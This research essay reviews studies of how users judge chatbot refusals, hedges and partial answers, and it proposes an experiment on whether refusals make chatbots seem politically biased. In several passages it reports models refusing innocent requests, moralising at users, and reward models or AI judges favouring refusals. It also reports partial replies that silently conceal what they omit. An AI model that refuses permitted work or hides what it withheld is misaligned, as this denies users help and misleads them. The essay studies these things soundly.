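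YouGov (2026) asked American adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they liked or preferred using most. ChatGPT got 33.7%, Gemini 18.2% and Claude 6.1%, with Grok lower still. Yet raters judged OpenAI's models the most slanted in the blind ratings of May 2025, so either ChatGPT's users don't notice the slant or other things matter more to them.

Chatbots differ in how familiar they are to the public. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Most opinions about Grok must therefore come from people who don't use it. A survey of 1,000 adults would include only about 80 Grok users, so percentages for that group would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing that to 5 points would require surveying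 about 5,000 adults.

People who don't use a chatbot may judge it by its owner and by what they read in the news. One critic told Fox News that Grok offered "a rare flash of transparency" because users could see its sources, and called the rest of the industry a black box. The same article mentions ties between the Democratic Party and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes Musk as an ally of Trump. None of these reasons involves refusals. In the blind ratings, which left out the owner's name, Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in xAI's models too.

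Chatbots with conservative brands don't always give conservative answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social media company, cited a handful of conservative outlets in the Brookings test, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes, so someone who judged it by its sources would have wrongly concluded that it was conservative. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to nearly every quiz question, yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

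Neither Democrats nor Republicans seem convinced by any of these reputations. Westwood told the Post that both "don't trust AI to be neutral" and are wary of using it when deciding how to vote.

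## How users judge refusals, hedges and partial answers

Several studies have measured how users react to refusals, mostly through satisfaction, votes or continued use. They show that users dislike refusals, and that how much depends on the wording and on what the model offers instead. None of the studies asked users whether a refusal made the model look politically biased.

### Five replies to the same request

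In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated replies from four simulated chatbots. Each chatbot covered one kind of safety concern: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information or privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, one while playing someone with a harmless motive and the other while playing someone with a malicious motive. For instance, a participant might play a medical student asking how vaccines work, or someone asking the same question to write a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. Each person rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings.

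GPT-4o had written five replies to every question in advance: a full answer, a refusal without a reason, a refusal with a reason, a redirection that declined but offered related information, and partial compliance. In this study, the partial replies never included a notice that anything was missing.

The table shows how far each reply's ratings differed from those of a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

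| Rating | Full answer | Flat refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfied | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Would use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Ethically appropriate | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparent | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
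| Frustrated | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbed | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |
| Complied with the request | – | −4.18 | −3.39 | −3.13 | −1.34 |

Partial compliance did best on every measure. Its penalty was 59% to 84% smaller than a flat refusal's. Participants also rated how far the chatbot should have complied and how well the reply matched their expectations. The match with expectations predicted the other ratings better than anything else.

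The user's motive hardly mattered overall, explaining at most 2.3% of the variation in any rating. Zheng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. Some participants got refusals only for their malicious questions, and the rest only for their harmless ones, so a participant's group can be worked out from their motive and whether the chatbot refused. The regression behind the claim includes all three factors, so it can't separate their effects.

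Adding up the coefficients still gives the average rating for each combination, and these averages mostly show the opposite. After a flat refusal, people with malicious motives were about 0.7 points more satisfied than people with harmless ones, and they rated the refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate. After partial compliance, the two groups were about equally satisfied. People seem to accept a flat refusal more readily when they can see what was wrong with the request.

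Participants rated ten things, but bias and honesty were not among them. The closest measure was transparency, meaning how open the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose. Partial compliance scored slightly better on this than an explained refusal, although the chatbot said it was withholding something only in the explained refusal. Participants noticed that partial compliance did less of what they asked, but they couldn't tell what was missing because they didn't see a full answer to the same question. A reply can therefore seem open because users can't easily see what it leaves out.

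The questions were also about safety rather than politics. One of the few that were close to political was about how inflation affects everyday life, and the malicious version of the user was writing a misleading speech for a political group. Someone who wants a speech for their own party probably doesn't see the request as malicious, so a refusal may annoy them more.

### Votes against refusals

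Participants in that experiment were playing a role, whereas people on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, bring their own requests. Two anonymous models reply to each request, and the user picks the better reply or calls a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single request.

Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as no access to live prices. Pasch calls a reply a disclaimer if it raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

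| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst, even after Pasch controlled for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the request. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

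One explanation is that people resent moral objections more than practical ones. Another is that a technical refusal is sometimes the better response. If one model refuses to give today's gold price because it lacks current data and the other gives a made-up figure, a sensible user may prefer the refusal.

Users were a little more forgiving when the request was plainly risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% when it did not. Most of the votes against ethical refusals came from people whose requests looked fairly innocent, because about 70% of these refusals were responses to requests the tool didn't flag, such as lighthearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

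#### AI judges are kinder to refusals

A follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of replies. GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal 31% of the time and Llama 27%, compared with 8% for people.

Those figures exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges called far fewer ties and so gave every kind of reply more wins. Comparing wins with losses avoids this problem. Ethical refusals had 0.16 wins per loss when people judged them, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, the ratios were much closer, at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.37. The AI judges therefore seem to favor ethical refusals in particular. Pasch suggests that safety training has made these models rate safety more highly in other models' replies, though the study didn't test this.

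Zheng and colleagues found a related mismatch in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. These models often ranked partial compliance last, although people preferred it to every kind of refusal. A developer that relies on such scores could end up training its chatbot to refuse in ways users dislike. The models in both studies are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

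### Which users prefer permissive models

An average vote hides differences between users. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to fit a discrete choice model. This kind of model gives each option a score, called its utility, and estimates from people's choices how much each feature raises or lowers that score. The paper's model estimates how much users want to make risky requests, and which language model they expect to serve them best given that it may refuse.

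A simplified example shows how refusals can affect that choice. Suppose a company's model gives answers worth 10 points to a user and a free, open-source model gives answers worth 7, while a refusal is worth nothing. Neither model refuses safe requests, but the company's model refuses 60% of risky requests and the open-source model refuses 5%.

| | Company's model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|
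| Safe request | 10 | 7 |
| Risky request | 0.40 × 10 = 4 | 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 |
| Risky request, if both refuse 5% | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 |

Someone with a safe request should choose the company's model, and someone with a risky request should choose the open-source one. If both models followed the same rules, every user would choose the company's model. Kireyev and Vitorino reach the same conclusions about the real market. Companies' models give better answers and have larger market shares but refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Making every developer follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further.

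Permissive models should appeal most to people whose requests other models might refuse. Someone could use one model for work and another for dark humor based on which will do the job, without having an opinion about whether either is neutral.

#### Do users leave after a refusal?

Votes show which reply people prefer, but not whether a refusal makes them leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this using logs of real conversations. Because models' replies vary randomly, nearly identical prompts can get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case.

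In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. Simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts often leave early anyway. For a model called Koala, the difference fell from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts.

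Reactions also depended on who was using the model. A refusal from GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in a general sample and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. For GPT-3.5 in the riskier sample, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. These users stayed, but probably not because they approved of the refusal.

#### Tastes in hedging

Users also disagree about hedging. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated another choice model from about 115,000 Arena votes. With accuracy, length and other features held constant, a user with average tastes would choose a reply with tentative hedging over one without it about 47.5% of the time, which is a very mild dislike. Tastes varied so much that they estimated about 37% of users would prefer the hedged reply.

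This result may not apply to political hedges, where the model avoids taking a position. Fradkin and colleagues found tentative hedging in 18% of replies to all kinds of requests, so many of those hedges probably only qualified a factual statement.

### How the wording judges the user

Linguists who study politeness use the word "face" for the self-image a person wants others to respect. Turning down a request threatens the other person's face, so people often soften a refusal with an apology or an excuse. The excuse also determines who seems at fault.

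In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 16 language models. They sent each model 200 harmful requests and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The examples in the table are invented and involve a user who wants a leaflet against immigration.

| Reason | Example | Where the fault seems to lie | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "I won't write this because it would spread harmful views." | With the user | 70% |
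| None | "I can't help with that." | Unclear | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to write campaign material." | With the company's rules | 6% |
| Inability | "I can't design leaflets." | With the model | 1% |

The refusals also did little to spare the user's feelings. Many described the request as wrong or recommended a morally better alternative, and the human-checked sample contained no hedges. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in no more than 4% by early 2026. Even when the request was about suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described it as wrong.

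A refusal can still convey judgement when it includes an apology. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to make the moral issue seem more serious, despite opening with an apology. Expressing concern can also convey judgement. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested suggested seeing a mental health professional, which implies that something is wrong with the user.

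This matters for perceived bias because users can infer more about values from a moral reason than from a practical one. The user who wanted the leaflet learns from the ethical refusal that the model treats their opinion as harmful, and may conclude that its developer disagrees with them. The policy-based refusal gives them less reason to think so, provided the model also refuses to write a leaflet in favor of immigration.

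That argument is plausible but untested. Li and colleagues studied what models wrote, not how users reacted. They also used harmful requests, which models may refuse more sternly than ordinary political ones. The votes in Pasch's study are consistent with the argument, since people disliked ethical refusals most, but people may also have voted that way simply because they dislike being lectured.

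### Disliking a refusal and suspecting bias

Suppose a user asks two models for a speech supporting a Republican candidate's tax plan. One model refuses, the other writes the speech, and the user votes for the model that wrote it. The user may think the first model is biased against Republicans, may think it avoids all campaign work, or may just need a speech and not have thought about why the model refused. The vote is the same in all three cases, but the user perceives bias only in the first.

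The vote also doesn't mean that the user considers the second model neutral, since they asked for a one-sided speech and got one. A permissive model can win nearly every vote against a model that refuses, even if its users think it leans left.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that people can judge a refusal's transparency separately from its helpfulness. Adding an explanation to a flat refusal removed 58% of the penalty on transparency but only 16% of the penalty on helpfulness, so a developer who measured only helpfulness would have missed most of the benefit.

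But annoyance can still color judgements of fairness, so even the answers to a direct question about bias may partly reflect irritation.

Perceived honesty is just as hard to infer from this evidence. People often distrust a person who won't take a side, but they may not distrust software for the same reason. Arena votes don't record whether a user thought a model was sincere. The transparency question measured how open a chatbot seemed about its decisions, so a user could find a model open about its rules and still think it was hiding an opinion.

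### What a developer can do

A developer that doesn't want its model to meet every political request in full has several alternatives to a flat refusal.

The easiest way to make a refusal more acceptable to users is to explain it. Explanations improved every rating in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, about 105 participants found brief denials more frustrating and less appropriate than informative ones. Longer ethical refusals also did better in the Arena votes. Kireyev found that short refusals from one version of GPT-4 reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, while long ones reduced it by 9.6, though the longer refusals may have differed in other ways.

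Which reason a model gives for refusing probably matters as much as whether it gives one. An ethical explanation could make the model seem both more open and more partisan. Citing a policy avoids judging the user, but few refusals do this, so there is little evidence on how users react. In the experiments on people, citing a personal policy of not discussing politics did not clearly increase trust.

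Partial compliance has the best ratings, but the version Zheng and colleagues tested worked by concealing what it left out. A user who later gets the full answer from another chatbot might feel deceived, and might suspect a political motive if the missing part favored one side. The votes Pasch studied suggest how users might rate a more candid version. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of their votes against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these answers may have given users more of what they wanted than partial compliance would.

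Presenting both sides is the only alternative supported by direct evidence from political questions. Stray and colleagues found high approval for balanced answers. Balanced answers work when the user asks a question, but not when they want a persuasive essay. In that case, the developer has to choose whether the model will write essays for both sides or for neither.

Declining consistently means refusing the same kind of request whichever side makes it. The studies of user reactions give no evidence on whether people notice this consistency or give a model credit for it. They do show that consistency is hard to achieve, because a model that refuses at random can look biased when it isn't. In the GPT-3.5 logs, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and users often got the content it had just refused.

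Suppose a model refuses each request with probability *r*, whichever party it concerns, and two people make matching requests for opposite parties. The chance that the model refuses exactly one is 2*r*(1 − *r*). If *r* is 50%, this happens in half of all pairs, and anyone who posts the two replies side by side will seem to have caught the model favoring a party. If *r* is 5% or 95%, it happens in only 9.5% of pairs, so a developer can reduce these accidental asymmetries by having the model refuse either almost every request of a given kind or almost none.

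## How to test the claim directly

No published experiment seems to vary a chatbot's refusals and measure how neutral or honest people find it. The closest, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with replies from an unnamed AI system that refused none, two or four of them. For some participants, the refusals included a brief reason, such as a lack of relevant information. Participants rated the system on 13 measures, including how trustworthy, competent and likable it seemed.

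Average ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at only about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated those as less accurate than true ones. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction to 1.9 when the system refused twice but made no significant difference when it refused four times. Only participants who strongly preferred definite answers rated the system higher when it never refused, by 0.41 points.

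These results don't settle the question about neutrality. Nahar and colleagues left out political topics and didn't ask about neutrality or honesty. Half of the answers were false, which may have affected opinions more than a few refusals did. With 121 people in the group that saw no refusals and 478 in the others, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

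Participants in the experiment rated the chatbot's answers as about equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused. This is some evidence that occasional refusals don't make a chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, unlike warnings on some headlines, which had that effect on unmarked ones. The result may not hold for political answers, which are harder to check.

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring honesty. In the study, 108 people decided whether phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with help from software. For ambiguous phrases, the software gave people the right label, the wrong label or no label, depending on their group. Its trustworthiness score, which included a rating from "dishonest" to "honest", was between 5.72 and 5.88 out of 7 in all three groups. But with about 36 people in each group, the researchers would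 probably have missed any difference smaller than two-thirds of a standard deviation. The task also gave people little reason to suspect that the software had a hidden motive for withholding a label.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or withheld it twice. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, withholding advice raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The second group was about three times as large, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average. In a political experiment, the two groups would probably be people whose side the chatbot refuses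 and people whose side it answers.

### The conversation

In the design proposed here, each participant reads twelve questions that different people supposedly asked the same unnamed chatbot. The questions cover six topics, with one liberal and one conservative question on each. On gun control, for example, one person asks why Republicans won't act on mass shootings, and another asks why Democrats want to take people's guns. Participants click to reveal each reply, as they did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. The replies are written in advance, so everyone in a group sees the same ones.

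The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three refusal patterns:

| Pattern | Refused from the first side | Refused from the second side |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Even refusals | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| One-sided refusals | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The last two patterns contain the same number of refusals, so any difference between them must come from which questions the chatbot refuses. In the even pattern, the chatbot refuses both questions on two topics. In the one-sided pattern, it refuses only liberal questions for half of the participants and only conservative questions for the other half.

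The researchers also vary the content of the answers. In the unslanted version, every answer gives one short paragraph to each side, whoever asked the question. In the slanted version, the answers are just as long but consistently give one side better arguments. If the chatbot also refuses one side's questions, the slant favors the other side. Combining three refusal patterns with two kinds of content gives six groups.

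Requests for persuasive essays would be less suitable, because changing the refusals would also change how much content participants saw for each side. If a chatbot refused four of one side's six essays, participants would get two essays for that side and six for the other.

The slant should be subtle. In a small experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot and 4.56 for one that opposed the participant's view, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. A slant that obvious could hide any effect of refusals.

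All refusals should use the same short sentence, such as "I can't help with that question." They should give no reason, because an ethical reason could suggest a political view. A later experiment could add reasons and vary them.

Most current models would refuse fewer than a third of the questions. If a model refuses 3% of political questions, about 69% of people who ask it twelve will see no refusals. The experiment would therefore show whether people draw the inference when refusals are easy to see, but not how often they draw it in everyday use.

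### The questions

Before the conversation, participants give their own position on each of the six topics. If they gave it afterwards, the answers they had just read could influence it. They then rate the chatbot on four separate judgements:

| Judgement | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Which side does this chatbot favor overall? | −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), with 0 for neither |
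| Honesty | How honest is this chatbot with the people who use it? | 1 to 7 |
| Usefulness | How useful would this chatbot be to you for political questions? | 1 to 7 |
| Attributed values | If this chatbot could decide the law on this topic, what would it choose? | −3 to +3 for each topic |

The two scales from −3 to +3 follow the one Silver and Shaw used for guesses about a speaker's hidden opinion. For neutrality, the researchers should analyze each rating's distance from zero, because positive and negative ratings would cancel out in an average.

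Earlier experiments offer other wordings. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) asked participants whether the models they had used were "biased in any way", but their answers don't show the direction of the bias. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a single question about how objective the chatbot's responses seemed and a published trust scale that separates moral trust from trust in performance. The moral part could supplement the honesty question, and the performance part the usefulness question.

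The question about values should also cover a topic that never came up in the conversation. If participants think a chatbot that refused conservative questions on guns and immigration would also favor higher taxes, they have inferred a general political outlook from its refusals.

### How many people it needs

To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

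*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 393 in each group.

The experiment should also test whether a lack of refusals makes slanted answers harder to recognize. Suppose that slanted content lowers perceived neutrality by 0.6 standard deviations when the chatbot sometimes refuses, but by only 0.4 when it never does. This difference of 0.2 is called an interaction. Estimating it involves four group averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Each group then needs about 785 people, or 4,710 for all six.

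Some participants will fail attention checks or misunderstand the instructions. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people and could use the data from 455. With losses at that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,200 people.

Real effects may be smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The stronger partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced ChatGPT's perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and participants' willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20, but it reduced general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. Combining the slanted and unslanted versions gives 1,570 people for each refusal pattern, enough to detect a difference of 0.10 between two patterns. Detecting an interaction that small would take about 3,140 people in each of the four groups compared, which is probably too expensive for a first experiment.

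### What each result would mean

The researchers should publish their predictions before collecting any data. The table gives a prediction for each of the three claims about users.

| Claim | Groups to compare | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see permissive models as less biased | No refusals and even refusals, with the same content | Ratings are closer to neutral without refusals | Ratings are about equally close to neutral, or closer with even refusals |
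| Users see permissive models as more honest | No refusals and even refusals, with the same content | Honesty ratings are higher without refusals | Honesty ratings are about equal, or higher with even refusals |
| Users infer a model's values from which topics it declines | One-sided refusals and even refusals, with unslanted content | After one-sided refusals, people think the chatbot opposes the side it refused | People attribute about the same values to the chatbot after both patterns |

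"About equal" needs a definition, because a small study can easily find no significant difference even when a real one exists. The researchers could require the 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations. With 785 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.1 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the experiment would usually meet that standard if the true difference were zero.

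Some of the claims could also hold without the others. If one-sided refusals made the chatbot seem biased but even refusals did not, users would be responding to how evenly it refuses, not how often. A company could then improve its reputation for neutrality by refusing both sides equally, without refusing less often. If people rated the permissive chatbot as more honest but no more neutral, they would be judging it much as Silver and Shaw's participants judged speakers who openly disagreed with them.

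Evidence for the claim about bias would not show that users are right. Rating slanted answers as closer to neutral is a mistake, so an interaction in the direction described above would be the clearest sign that a lack of refusals misleads people.

### How the experiment could go wrong

#### Participants miss the refusals

Some participants will skim the replies and may miss the refusals. If 60% notice them, and noticing them changes ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect is 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 1,090 people in each group, instead of the 393 needed if everyone noticed.

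After the ratings, participants should say how many questions the chatbot refused and which side had asked those questions. The researchers can run a pilot and make the refusals more prominent until most people answer correctly. But in the main experiment, they should not exclude people who answer incorrectly. It is easier to remember that a chatbot refused nothing than to recall which side it refused, so excluding people would remove more inattentive participants from some groups than from others.

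A separate analysis of people who noticed the refusals is still useful as a secondary check. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot with an assigned party and position. One effect disappeared when they looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, so they interpreted that result cautiously.

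People who see no refusals may not notice that, because they have no other chatbot to compare with. After the main ratings, participants could read a short conversation with a second chatbot that has a different refusal pattern, then say which of the two is more neutral. A permissive chatbot might look neutral only in this comparison, in which case the result would apply mainly to people who use several chatbots.

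#### Refusals shorten the conversation

A refusal takes one sentence and an answer takes two paragraphs, so participants who see four refusals read about a third less and have less evidence about the chatbot's content. An extra group could read the same conversation as the group with even refusals, without the four refused questions. Any difference between these two groups would come from the refusals. Any difference between the extra group and the group that read all twelve answers would come from length or the additional topics.

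In a live conversation, refusals can also make people leave, as Kireyev found. The people who stay are likely to be more tolerant of refusals, so their ratings would understate the harm. A fixed conversation reduces this problem, but the researchers should still report how many people in each group finished.

#### Annoyance spreads to every rating

People annoyed by a refusal may give the chatbot low ratings for everything, even when a survey asks about each quality separately. Nahar and colleagues combined the 13 ratings in their experiment into one score because they were so closely related. Stray and colleagues also found strong correlations between their seven ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, and they cite studies of news in which judgements of accuracy, fairness and honesty formed a single factor.

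The best check is a second extra group that gets an error message, such as "Something went wrong", in place of each refusal in the even pattern. An error is annoying but implies no political judgement. If perceived neutrality falls as much after errors as after refusals, annoyance is the likely cause.

Participants could also rate something that refusals should not affect, such as how clearly the answers are written. If that rating falls too, annoyance is probably affecting the other ratings. Questions about which way the chatbot leans are less vulnerable, because annoyance alone is no reason to call a chatbot liberal rather than conservative. But people may assume that an annoying chatbot favors the other side, so the researchers should check whether liberals and conservatives agree on which way it leans.

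The two extra groups, both with unslanted answers, would bring the total to 6,280 people, so the study would need to recruit about 8,300 to allow for losses. Nahar and colleagues paid $2.94 for a session that typically lasted about 17 minutes. At that rate, paying all the recruits would cost about $24,000 before recruitment fees.

#### Participants recognize the brand

Removing the chatbot's name may not hide its identity. People might take a permissive chatbot for Grok and a cautious one for Claude, then rate the company instead of the replies. One model should write all the replies, and the researchers should remove any phrases associated with a particular product.

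At the end, participants should guess which company made the chatbot and say how confident they are. If the guesses differ between groups, part of the effect may come from the company's reputation. The researchers should then check whether the effect also appears among people who had no idea who made the chatbot. That comparison is only suggestive, since the refusals may have influenced who made a guess.

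#### People already think the chatbot is neutral

Removing refusals may seem to have no effect if participants already rate the unslanted answers as highly neutral, because those ratings have little room to rise. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, only 11.5% of respondents thought it portrayed some parties more favorably than others. A pilot would show whether the unslanted answers get similar ratings. More contentious topics could make opinions of the unslanted chatbot more varied, and the slanted version leaves more room for ratings to improve.

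#### One session is too short

People form opinions of the chatbots they use over weeks or months, and twelve questions may be too few to create a lasting impression. Most of the effects in Kim and colleagues' experiment had disappeared by a second survey at least four weeks later.

The researchers could invite some participants back for three more sessions with the same chatbot and new questions. If the effect grew from session to session, a single session would underestimate it. If it stayed near zero after four sessions, short exposure would be a less convincing explanation for a null result. In Kim and colleagues' study, 82% of participants returned once. At that rate, the researchers would need to invite about 480 people from each group to have 393 at the end, and more if some dropped out at every session.
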